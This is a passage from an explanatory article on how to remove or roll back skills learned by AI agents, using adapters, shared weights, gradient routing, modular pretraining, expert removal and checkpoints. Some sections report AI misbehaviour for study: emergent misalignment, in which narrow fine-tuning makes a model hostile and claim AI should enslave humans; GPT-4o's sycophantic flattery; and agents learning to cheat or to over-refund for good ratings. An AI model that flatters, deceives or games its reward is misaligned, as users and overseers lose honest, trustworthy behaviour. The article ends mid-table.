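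If each adapter affected only its own target, leaving one out should have largely restored the original answers. The model often recovered only a little, because the other 19 adapters also suppressed the missing adapter's target. A shop could therefore delete an adapter's file and subtract the adapter correctly, yet still see much of its effect because other adapters were producing the same behaviour.

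This may happen less with ordinary skills. An adapter that suppresses one person's details can easily suppress similar details about others, while an adapter for refunds is less likely to teach the model how to send notifications. Still, two adapters trained on the same shop's conversations would probably overlap a good deal, for example in the shop's tone and returns policy.

Wang and colleagues developed a merging method that reduces harmful overlap between adapters. It keeps only the main directions of each adapter's update, scales down unusually large parts, and adjusts the directions of all the adapters together. After the adjustment, leaving out an adapter restored its target more clearly. The method also outperformed plain addition. After 50 requests, one model still answered 31.4% of image questions about information it should have forgotten, compared with 47.9% for plain addition,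 and it did better on information it should have kept. But the processed form of each adapter depends on all the others, so the team has to rebuild the merge to remove one and can't just subtract its original file.

### What separation costs

| Arrangement | Extra memory | Speed | How one skill can use another | Removing a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompts in separate calls | 20 rows per skill | Two skills take 1.6 to 2.1 times as long as one call | Through the text passed between calls | Exact |
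| WeAct | About 3% more weights for three adapters | Switching takes 3% to 8% of the time | Through the shared conversation | Exact for the weights |
| READ, kept separate | 80 to 167 MB | 10% to 28% slower than the base model | New skills use patterns from old ones | Exact only for the newest skill |
| READ, merged into the model | None while running | Within about 1% of the base model | As above | Needs the original weights and a new merge |
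| Merging with trimming or scaling | None while running | Same as the base model | Through overlaps that are hard to control | Needs a new merge, and some of the effect may remain |

Switching adapters in WeAct takes time partly because the model has to rebuild its stored calculations for the conversation so far, which depend on the active weights. In a controlled comparison, WeAct's agent still finished faster than the fully fine-tuned model, by 20% with the fixed order and 33% with free choice. Training the three adapters took 7% less computation than full fine-tuning, but nearly twice as much as training the single large adapter.

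Keeping skills apart can also reduce performance. Li and colleagues found that READ's merged model scored 0.064 higher on average than a system that always picked the right adapter for each task. Part of that gain may come from the extra training, but some could come from skills using what others had learned. If so, removing one skill may weaken others that draw on it.

Switching adapters in a fixed order looks like the best arrangement for the shop. Sharing weights would help the three steps little, and being able to remove one adapter exactly is worth a few per cent of extra time. The shop should still rerun the whole refund sequence after replacing an adapter, because the next step will receive different text.

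## Why changes to shared weights are hard to isolate

Adapters at least keep each skill in its own file. If the shop instead trains its lookup, refund and notification procedures into the model's own weights, all three skills depend on the same numbers. The shop can still restore an old copy of the whole model, but undoing only the refund training is much harder.

### One training step and two skills

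Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a set of examples. Let $L_k$ be the loss on refunds and $L_j$ the loss on notifications. The gradient of a loss, written $g_k$ or $g_j$, lists how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. A training step for refunds moves the weights $\theta$ a short distance against the refund gradient:

$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,g_k$$

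Here $\eta$ is the step size. If the step is small, the notification loss changes by roughly its own gradient times the movement:

$$L_j(\theta')-L_j(\theta)\approx g_j\cdot(-\eta\,g_k)=-\eta\,g_j\cdot g_k$$

The dot product $g_j\cdot g_k$ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose the model has only two weights, with $g_k=(1,0)$, $g_j=(-0.6,0.8)$ and a step size of 0.1. The dot product is $1\times(-0.6)+0\times0.8=-0.6$, so the step raises the notification loss by about 0.06 while lowering the refund loss by about 0.1. Someone testing only refunds would see only the improvement.

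If the two skills used entirely different weights, each skill's gradient would be zero wherever the other's was nonzero, so the dot product of the gradients would be zero. The dot product can be nonzero when the skills share weights.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Refund training may take thousands of steps, and the refund loss doesn't count mistakes in notifications. Small declines in the quality of notifications can therefore add up until the model can no longer write a correct one. Researchers have called this catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s, and it probably explains some of the erosion in self-evolving agents that retrain their models.

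The usual remedy is to mix examples of the old skill into the new training data. In the two-weight example, training on both skills at once steps against the sum of the gradients, $(0.4, 0.8)$, and both losses fall by 0.04. The shop's agent can still send notifications, but it learns refunds less than half as fast as it would by training on refunds alone. The shop also has to store examples of every skill it wants to protect.

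The formula also predicts fairly well what a language model will forget. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained five models on questions each model had answered wrongly, then retested them on questions they had answered correctly. Among the correct questions whose gradients conflicted with the new training, the models forgot more of the third with the strongest conflict than of the third with the weakest, in all 20 combinations of model and question set. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, for example, Qwen2.5-7B forgot 36.0% of the strongly conflicting questions and 0.9% of the weakly conflicting ones. The difference was sometimes tiny, though. On medical questions, one model forgot 12.6% of the strongly conflicting questions and 11.1% of the weakly conflicting ones.

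The team then split the dot product into the contribution of each weight. Typically, half to three quarters of the weights contributed towards forgetting. The shop therefore can't expect to find a handful of conflicting weights and leave the rest alone.

### Harm that the formula misses

The formula holds only for small steps, and it can miss serious damage. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights by reinforcement learning on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order.

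| Score on | After code | After maths | After question answering | After writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 52.67 | 50.69 | 50.99 | 50.47 |
| Maths | 59.63 | 66.49 | 59.90 | 57.66 |
| Question answering | 60.89 | 60.52 | 62.34 | 62.34 |
| Writing | 82.40 | 81.44 | 81.79 | 86.52 |

The maths score fell 8.8 points after the maths training stage, mostly during the question-answering stage. Yet in a separate run that trained on all the tasks together, the gradients for maths and question answering were nearly perpendicular across the whole model, so the formula would predict little harm.

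Ding and colleagues therefore add a second term. If later training moves the weights by $\delta$ in total, the loss on the older skill changes by exactly

$$g_j\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}\bar H_j\,\delta$$

where $\bar H_j$ describes how sharply that loss curves along the way. Once a skill is well trained, its gradient is close to zero, so the first term predicts almost no harm from any movement. The second term can still be large. Suppose the notification loss is $5w^2$ and training has brought the weight $w$ to 0, where the gradient is also 0. If refund training then moves $w$ to 0.1, the notification loss rises by 0.05. If the loss were $0.5w^2$, the same movement would raise it by only 0.005.

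So the damage depends on whether later training moves the weights in a direction the older skill is sensitive to. In the experiment, the maths loss curved four to seven times as sharply along a selected part of the later update as along comparable random directions. This fits the explanation but doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy came from curvature.

### Superposition

Skills as different as maths and creative writing can interfere with each other even in a model with billions of weights. One likely reason is superposition. A network represents a feature, such as "the customer is asking for money back", as a direction in a list of internal numbers. It can represent more features than the list has numbers, but then the directions can't all be perpendicular, so changing one feature can affect others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small networks pack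 features together in this way when each feature is rarely active.

For example, a model can represent three features with two numbers if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two directions is then −0.5, so raising one feature by 1 lowers the value the model reads for each of the others by 0.5. This interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together, but changing either number affects at least two features.

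Larger models have more room to keep tasks separate. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained language models from scratch and inserted 100 examples of an artificial comparison task every 100 batches. They then measured how closely the gradients from ordinary text aligned with the task's gradient in the neurons most involved in the task. The average similarity was 0.10 in a model with 20 million weights, though it varied widely, and almost exactly zero in a model with 1 billion. Smaller models tended to learn a little from each set of examples and lose it before the next set arrived.

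This is good evidence that increasing model size reduces interference, at least for that task. Larger models can still have the problem, since the model that lost 8.8 points in maths was four times as large as the one with almost no measured interference.

### Why models share weights anyway

Keeping every skill in its own weights would prevent this kind of interference, but it would also prevent skills from helping each other. Sharing more weights increases the potential for both effects. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) defines them by the sign of the same dot product. If the notification gradient were $(0.6,0.8)$ instead of $(-0.6,0.8)$, the refund step would lower the notification loss by 0.06. Such a gradient is quite plausible for the shop, because both skills have to work out which items a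 customer returned.

In *SCALAR*, Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested different amounts of weight sharing between skills in Craftax, a survival game. In their system, a language model proposes skills with preconditions and effects, and reinforcement learning trains a small network for each. They compared fully separate networks, networks with one or two shared early layers, and a single shared network. On a skill that required killing eight orcs, sharing one or two layers gave a success rate of about 60%, while full separation and full sharing both gave about 50%. Partial sharing also did best on the other three tasks, probably because all the skills require perceiving the surroundings but each requires a different way of acting on them.

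Partial sharing complicates rollback. If the shop restores last month's final layers for one skill, they will run on top of this month's shared layers, a combination nobody has tested. Adding a skill in SCALAR also creates new versions of the earlier skills, because SCALAR keeps training them alongside the new one to prevent their performance from declining.

Separation doesn't always improve performance either. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) compared a network of 50 units with one split into two modules of 25. Each network learned the positions of six plants on a dial in summer and winter, with a fixed angle between the two seasons. It then learned a second set of plants, for which the angle was the same, slightly different or very different, before returning to the first set.

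When the networks' internal activity spread over many dimensions, the two designs did about equally well. When it had few dimensions and the angles were very different, the single network confused the second rule with the first, while the split network mostly kept them apart. These were tiny networks, and the team varied the number of dimensions by changing the size of the starting weights, which also affects training in other ways. The team didn't test removing a learned task. A developer who wants to be able to remove a skill may have reason to separate it even if separation doesn't improve performance.

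### Looking for a capability after training

If a model has already learned everything in shared weights, the shop might still be able to find the part that handles refunds. Bair, Xu and colleagues searched for such parts in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). They looked among attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words the model draws on at each point. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and switching them off one at a time is slow. The team instead switched off different groups of heads, measured the score each time, and worked out statistically which heads mattered most, using as few as 100 tests.

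In six models, switching off the five attention heads that mattered most for maths lowered scores on school maths problems by 23 to 61 percentage points, while average scores on four general tests fell by no more than 1.3 points. Heads found with one set of maths problems also mattered for another, so they seem to matter for maths rather than just for one test.

There are several reasons for caution about calling these heads a module, though they look a lot like one. When the team kept the maths heads and switched off most of the others, the model did badly at maths, so the maths heads, though necessary, are not sufficient. The team also set aside "universal" heads that many tasks need. Switching off one of these in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its scores by 81 points in maths, 63 in code and 38 on the general tests. The search also isn't very stable. With 100 tests, it found on average only a third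 of the five heads that ranked highest when the team switched off each head separately.

### Finding a part does not show how to edit it

Switching off a component shows whether the model needs it for a task, but not whether it contains the procedure. If the shop disconnected its payment system, refunds would stop, even though the returns policy isn't stored there. The shop also wants the agent to keep paying refunds, but to pay £20 instead of £80. Knowing which heads matter isn't enough to work out what their weights should be.

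In 2023, Hase and colleagues traced the layers where models seemed to store particular facts and found that these weren't reliably the best layers to edit.

In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to restore a lost ability. A version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised in maths scored 12.3% on science questions in nine languages, while its general-purpose counterpart scored 25.5%. They gave both models the same inputs and found the channels (single numbers in the models' internal outputs) that differed most. They then moved the maths model's weights behind those channels, 4.73% of the total, part of the way towards the general model's values. Its science score rose to 16.0%, while its maths score fell from 88.2% to 87.4%.

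That recovers just over a quarter of the gap. With some further training, the science score rose to 19.2%, closing about half the gap, but the maths score fell to 85.0%. Even this may overstate how much science ability was recovered. Guessing would score about 25% because the questions have four possible answers, so part of the improvement could come from giving answers in the expected format.

The overlaps that Jin and colleagues report only partly support their description of the channels for different abilities as naturally disentangled. The channels seem to separate languages better than subjects. English maths and Arabic maths shared about a quarter of their most distinctive channels, but maths and science shared 68% in English and 81% in Arabic. A shop looking for its refund skill might likewise find channels for customer service in English, which its notifications would also need.

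Improvements can be just as hard to isolate. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for heads whose removal makes a model better at a task. They chose up to three heads using one set of questions and tested the effect of removing them on another set. Scores rose by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points across all 12 combinations of model and task.

Their explanation uses a simplified model with two tasks that share an input. Suppose the first task should ignore this input, giving it a coefficient of 0, and the second needs a coefficient of 2. Training on both settles on 1, which leaves each task with a squared error of 1. If one head carries only the shared input, removing it cuts the first task's error to 0 but raises the second's to 4. The harm to the second task is shown only for the simplified model, and real models may gain from losing heads for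 other reasons. Still, it suggests that an apparent fault in one skill may be a compromise with another. An engineer who removed a head to fix how an agent handles refunds would need to check all the agent's other skills.

Some researchers avoid the search altogether by deciding during training where a capability should go.

### Comparing two versions of a model

If the shop has copies of the model from before and after the refund training, it can subtract one set of weights from the other to find exactly what changed. When Ding and colleagues did this for models they had each trained on one subject, 77% to 89% of the weights had barely changed. The neurons that changed most also overlapped little between subjects. From the weights alone, maths and question answering would look like nearly separate modules.

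The subjects look much less separate when compared by their most active neurons than by the neurons that training changed most. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the most active neurons for maths and question answering had an overlap of 0.515, while the most changed neurons had an overlap below 0.19 for every pair of subjects. Training on question answering could therefore make the model worse at maths by changing neurons that maths relies on, even if maths training had hardly changed them.

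The largest weight changes aren't necessarily the most important ones either. In Jin and colleagues' work, only 3.8% to 5.6% of the channels whose activity differed most between the two models were also among those whose weights differed most, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

Ding and colleagues selected parts of the question-answering update that seemed likely to hurt maths, based on how much each part had changed, whether both subjects used it and whether their changes to it conflicted. They then reversed those parts without further training. Reversing up to 9.8% of the update recovered about 3.8 points of maths accuracy, or 57% of what had been lost, and changed question answering only slightly. This shows that an update to shared weights can be partly rolled back, though the evidence comes from one pair of subjects in one model.

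A short round of extra maths training after all four stages worked better, raising the maths score from 57.66 to 66.04 with limited changes elsewhere. This repaired the model rather than rolling it back, but it suggests that much of the "forgotten" ability was still in the weights.

### Narrow training with broad effects

All these comparisons assume that somebody knows which other skills to check, but fine-tuning can change behavior that hardly anybody would think to check. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model also gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

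The effect disappeared when users in the training data requested insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain it. The model seems to have learned something more general from answers that deceived the user. A shop that trained its agent on conversations in which staff talked customers out of valid refunds might face a similar risk, and tests of the refund skill wouldn't reveal it.

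Later work produced the effect with other narrow data, including bad medical advice. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) needed only a single adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank. An adapter can therefore be tiny and easy to delete, yet affect nearly everything the model does.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers helped explain what had happened by comparing models' internal activity before and after the narrow training. They found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled the bad behaviour and could help predict which models would show it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. This is encouraging, but the comparison worked partly because the researchers already knew that something was wrong.

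### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a less extreme version of the problem with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon noticed that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially thought that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

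One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The results of OpenAI's standard tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

OpenAI first edited the model's system prompt, which was quick and reduced some of the harm. On 28 April it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. The rollback removed the sycophancy that the update had added, along with any improvements.

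OpenAI's account doesn't establish which combination of changes was responsible. Finding out could be expensive, because even three changes have eight possible combinations. The old model and the released one cover two, so the company might have to train and test six more. OpenAI didn't need to do this to restore the whole model. But any business whose agent automatically used the latest version would have had its model replaced twice within a week, and would have needed to rerun its tests each time.

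## Training a model so that a capability can be removed

OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update only by restoring the whole previous model, because ordinary training spreads each change across weights that other capabilities also use. Developers can instead decide beforehand which weights the training for each capability may change. If the shop's model learned to handle refunds mainly in one reserved part of the network, the shop could later switch that part off and keep the rest.

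Researchers have mostly developed this idea to keep dangerous knowledge, such as virology that could help somebody make a weapon, out of models that the public can use. Their experiments therefore measure how completely they can remove knowledge, and show much less about restoring an earlier version of a skill.

### Choosing which weights an example may change

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the basic method. Before each training step, gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask $m$, which depends on the label of the training example. In simplified form, the step becomes

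$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,(m\odot g)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The mask has a 1 for each weight that the example may change and a 0 for each weight that it may not. Suppose a model has one shared weight and one reserved for refunds, and a refund example has the gradient $(0.8, 0.6)$. With the mask $(0,1)$ and a step size of 0.1, the shared weight stays where it is and the reserved one falls by 0.06. Both weights still help to produce the model's answer, because the mask affects only what the model learns from the example.

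The team tested this on a small model with 28 million weights, which they trained from scratch on children's stories. They added extra neurons and steered into these what the model learned from stories about forests and trees. They then deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

If every forest story has a label, leaving those stories out of the training data is a simpler way to get this result. With complete labels, this filtering held up best when the team retrained the models on forest stories. But when the team labelled only some of the forest stories, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption, in which labelled examples build features in the reserved part that also help to predict similar unlabelled examples, leaving less for the other weights to learn.

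Absorption makes the method more tolerant of missing labels, but it also makes a module's boundaries less precise. In another model, the team routed only the word "California" to a single internal number, but words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became linked to it too. A part of the network reserved for refunds might also absorb some of what the model learns about exchanges.

In an online discussion of *Gradient Routing*, a member of the team said that the early version of the method, as applied to the story model, "hurts performance a lot", and that masking individual weights worked much better than masking the activity passing between them.

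### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed that improvement in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Each article's label determined how the model was trained on it.

| Label | Active parts of the network | Parts the article updates |
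|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | The reserved part only |
| Not biology (a tenth of the other articles) | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |
| No label (the remaining articles) | All | All |

Articles with the label "not biology" train the network to manage without the reserved part, so switching it off later does less damage.

The team compared this method with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38%, for example, means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 38% less training.

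| Compute penalty on | Selective masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and the environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography and history | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The filters have negative penalties in the last row because the training they saved went to other articles. Selective masking removed slightly more biology than either filter, probably because the reserved part absorbed some of the biology in articles on other subjects. It also substantially weakened the model in neighbouring subjects.

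Further training on biology could restore the knowledge, but slowly. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology to match an ordinary model again, the same number as a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model treated with RMU, a popular unlearning method that adjusts a finished model to disrupt its internal response to unwanted text, needed only 13 million. By this measure, switching off the reserved part removed the knowledge about as thoroughly as never training on the subject.

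To test the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network, whereas all of it would have leaked with filtering. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, all of which are tiny by current standards.

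The more important result for the shop is that the Wikipedia model already had a compute penalty of 85% on biology before the team switched anything off, so it had never learned the subject well. This is acceptable if the aim is to get rid of biology, but the shop wants a refund skill that works until there is a reason to remove it. With looser masking and a larger reserved part, the penalty was 30% before removal and 88% afterwards, which seems much closer to a usable module.

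### One module for each capability

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) set out to keep each capability useful as well as removable. Their method, GRAM, gives each layer of the network a large core that is always active and a small module for each special domain. They trained a model with 800 million weights on about 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

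Text from a domain activates the core and that domain's module. It always updates the module and updates the core about half the time. General text always activates and updates the core. About a fifth of the time, it also activates and updates a random module, so that the core learns to work with modules on or off.

Letting domain text update the core helps the model learn but weakens the separation. Roland and colleagues measured this tradeoff on small models trained on stories, with a few topics kept in separate modules. In their scoring, a model that scores 1 matches an ordinary model at the end of training, and a model that scores 0.7 matches an ordinary model 70% of the way through.

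| | Topic text never updates the core | Topic text always updates the core |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Topic with its module on | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Topic with its module off | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Topic with its module off, after further training on it | 0.78 | 0.97 |

With full sharing, the model learned the topics best, but switching off a module had little effect, and a small amount of further training restored nearly everything that was lost. The main experiments used intermediate levels of sharing.

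Even with no sharing, the score with the module off is far above zero, because a model that is good at writing stories can write a passable one on almost any topic. In one example, a boy hears a strange whirring sound outside his home before dawn. The model continued the story with a small, glowing alien when the module for alien encounters was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

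GRAM's main advantage is that it takes less compute than filtering. To offer five versions of the 800-million-weight model, one with no special domain and four with one domain each, a developer using filtering would have to train five models. GRAM came close to their results with a single training run, using about a fifth of the total compute. Its results also stayed reasonably close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and both methods removed capabilities more thoroughly as the models grew.

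Adapters, trained afterwards on a core that had never seen the special domains, did about as well as GRAM in the main test. But they got worse when several were active at once, while GRAM's modules could be combined without loss. GRAM also removed capabilities more effectively when half the training data had no labels. The removed domains then scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters, though GRAM scored slightly lower on general text (0.96 against 0.99 for filtering).

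### Moving knowledge out of an existing model

All of these methods require training the model from the start, which the shop can't do. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, started from finished models instead. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Two of the three models they used have 256 experts per layer and use eight at a time.

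REX adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from the ones that hazardous text relies on most compared with general text. It weakens the originals and then continues training. During this training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text runs without them and updates only the original ones. Both kinds of text also train the router, which learns to send hazardous text to the new experts. The developer then removes those experts and cleans up what is left with a light version of RMU.

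The table shows the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%. For the last three rows, the team trained each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, without the life-science material.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts removed, no clean-up | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
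| Clean-up of the original model only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| New experts removed, then clean-up | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Clean-up only, then further training | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Removal and clean-up, then further training | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Removal and clean-up, then further training with the new experts temporarily back in place | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

Removing the experts removed only part of the knowledge, since all three models still scored far above chance before the clean-up. The knowledge seems to have been both in the new experts and in the rest of the model. Putting the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so they were enough to supply the knowledge, although before the clean-up the model scored fairly well without them. The new experts do hold specific knowledge, since removing them from Intern-S2 before the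 clean-up lowered its score by 15 points, while removing the same number of other experts at random made almost no difference.

The bottom two rows show that the protection depends on who does the further training. The strongest results require that person to have the removable experts, so that new hazardous knowledge is stored in those experts and removed with them. Someone who downloads the public version can't train it this way. Ordinary training of that version restored a large part of the lost score, even though the training data contained no life-science material. Still, less of the score returned than with clean-up alone, where nearly all of it came back.

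The removals damaged other capabilities unevenly. Qwen3.5's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, biology and health subjects made up 15% of the test's questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the decline. Removing cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4 lowered its score on school maths from 71.4% to 53.6%, though further training restored most of the loss.

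REX needs far less computation than training a new model. Moving the biology took 209 to 273 million tokens, and moving the cybersecurity took at most about 12 million. The experiments are less informative about label errors, because the hazardous text came from one collection and the general text from another. The general collection is educational web text, which must contain some biology, so the labels weren't perfect, but the experiments didn't vary the error rate.

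### How far this carries over to agent skills

The shop may have enough data. Ten thousand refund conversations of 700 tokens each would come to 7 million tokens, about as many as REX used for cybersecurity. Deciding what counts as refund text is harder. Virology papers come from recognisable sources, while a customer may ask about a refund, an exchange and a late parcel in the same message.

Handling refunds also overlaps more with the shop's other skills than virology does with most of what a model learns. If the model learns to identify returned items in the refund module, switching that module off could also make it worse at notifications, much as removing biology made it worse at medicine. If it learns this in the core instead, most of the refund skill may remain after the module is switched off.

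An agent with its refund module off wouldn't necessarily stop issuing refunds either. Like the story model that replaced an alien with robots, it might substitute a plausible alternative, such as a less accurate refund amount. Shilov and colleagues also expect that people could supply removed knowledge in the prompt. An agent's context often contains skill files and notes on old jobs, which could teach it the refund procedure again without any training. To stop refunds reliably, the shop would have to block the agent's access to the payment system.

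Some evidence concerns learned behaviour rather than knowledge, though it does not come from agents like the shop's. Cloud and colleagues trained a simulated agent to reach two kinds of square on a small grid, diamonds and ghosts, with a separate expert for each. The training program received labels showing which kind the agent had reached in only a fraction of attempts. With 5% of the squares labelled, the agent relying on its diamond expert headed for diamonds about as well as agents trained by rival methods with six times as many labels.

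*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) comes closer to what the shop needs. Its method trains two adapters by reinforcement learning. When a monitor detects cheating in an attempt, the method routes that attempt into one of the adapters, which the developer removes before release. If the shop's agent had learned to earn good customer ratings by refunding too much, the shop could use something like this to remove the overpayment and keep the rest of the refund skill. However, the paper reports that the method can fail to remove the cheating, and suggests that the removable adapter may also learn things the real task needs.

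### Removing a skill is not restoring it

Suppose the shop trained a module to handle refunds correctly in January, but more training in February made it wrongly refund whole orders. Switching the module off removes the fault, but it also removes the skill learned in January, which the shop wants back.

It could load a saved copy of January's module. But if February's training also changed the core, as training on domain text often does in GRAM, the old module would be untested with the new core. Partly shared networks have the same problem. Freezing the core would solve it, but the module would then effectively be an adapter.

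A developer could also give each round of training a new module, so that they could switch off February's module and keep January's. Roland and colleagues trained up to 20 story modules in one model without the separation between them collapsing. But those modules covered different topics, and the model learned them all together. Successive versions of one skill would build on each other, and nobody has shown that a developer could cleanly remove a version from the middle of the sequence.

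### Checkpoints and retraining

The simplest way to restore an earlier skill is to save a full copy of the model, called a checkpoint, before each round of training. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so twelve monthly checkpoints need about 192 GB, which is cheap to store. A checkpoint that also saves the full state of the training program can be several times larger.

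If the fault came from round $k$ of $n$, the shop can load the checkpoint from before round $k$ and repeat the $n-k$ rounds that followed, without the unwanted data. If it discovers a fault from March after December's training, it has to repeat nine rounds. If it discovers the fault before April's training, it doesn't have to repeat any.

| | Switch off a reserved part | Load a checkpoint | Load a checkpoint and retrain |
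|---|---|---|---|
| What the shop needs in advance | Labels and a reserved part | A copy from before the fault | That copy and all the later training data |
| The refund skill afterwards | Missing or weaker | As it was before the fault | As before the fault, plus later good training |
| What other skills learned since | Mostly kept | Lost | Learned again |
| How exact it is | Approximate | Exact | Free of the unwanted data, but the weights will differ |
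| Computation | Almost none | Almost none | Every round since the fault |

Researchers who study deleting data from models use retraining as their standard of comparison. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) defines exact unlearning as producing a model whose outputs are statistically indistinguishable from those of a model trained from scratch without the deleted data. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) notes that retraining is widely regarded as the gold standard, even though it requires much more computing and storage.

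Those costs are the main argument for GRAM when the unwanted knowledge came from the model's original training, since retraining would mean paying for that training again. For skills that the shop adds later, the training rounds it would have to repeat are short, and the checkpoints are small enough to keep. Checkpoints therefore seem the better choice for the shop, provided it has its own copy of the model rather than renting access from a supplier.

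A model retrained without the unwanted data still needs regression tests, because random differences between training runs can change how well it does other things. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) avoids these differences by recording the original training in enough detail to replay it without the deleted data and get bit-for-bit identical weights each time. So far this works for models with about a billion weights on a single graphics processor, with the same software and hardware settings as the original training. It doesn't work for an existing model without such a record.

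The shop also has to identify all the data that contains examples of the fault. If the agent refunded whole orders throughout March and the shop used those conversations as training examples in April, a model retrained without only March's training data would learn the fault again from April's.

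## Undoing what an agent did with a faulty skill

Restoring an old skill file, adapter or checkpoint can bring back an earlier version of an agent, but it doesn't undo what the agent did in the meantime. On Wednesday the shop replaces Monday's faulty refund skill (version 7) with the previous one (version 6), which takes about a minute. By then the agent has used version 7 on three days to pay customers, send emails, change order records and save notes. The shop may also have built new skills or training data from those runs.

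### What restoring the folder leaves behind

Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, measured how much a rollback restores. They changed the prompt of a simulated airline's customer-service agent, then put the saved prompt back. On 95% of the test tasks, the outcome was the same as before the change, which is also how often two runs of the unchanged agent agreed. They also hid the old prompt and had a model try to reverse the change, which worked less well than restoring the saved copy. Three attempts matched the original agent on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, compared with 98% for the unchanged agent on the same tasks.

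While the changes were live, however, each of three new prompts altered the outcome of 24% to 28% of tasks, compared with 8% from chance alone. New failures and new successes roughly cancelled out, so the average success rate alone would have shown almost no effect.

Wang and Qi propose that a change may go live without human approval only if the platform has kept the old version and has measured how reliable its automatic checks are. The shop's refund skill could meet both conditions, so the rule seems too lenient for skills that move money. It depends on how easily the shop can undo the edit, not on what the agent can do before then. Wang and Qi do note that effects such as refunds need separate tracking.

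### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own state from the state of the world. The harness can always roll back the agent's context by deleting the later text, but whether a change to the world can be undone depends on the action. An action is reversible if another action can restore exactly what was there before, compensable if another action can offset it at an acceptable cost, and irreversible if nothing can.

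*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. There must be a complete record of the earlier state, whoever undoes the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. If an agent refunds a customer £80 instead of £20, only the first requirement is met. The shop knows the correct amount, but it can't take the extra £60 out of the customer's bank account, and the customer may have spent it.

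| What version 7 left behind | Class | What the shop can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
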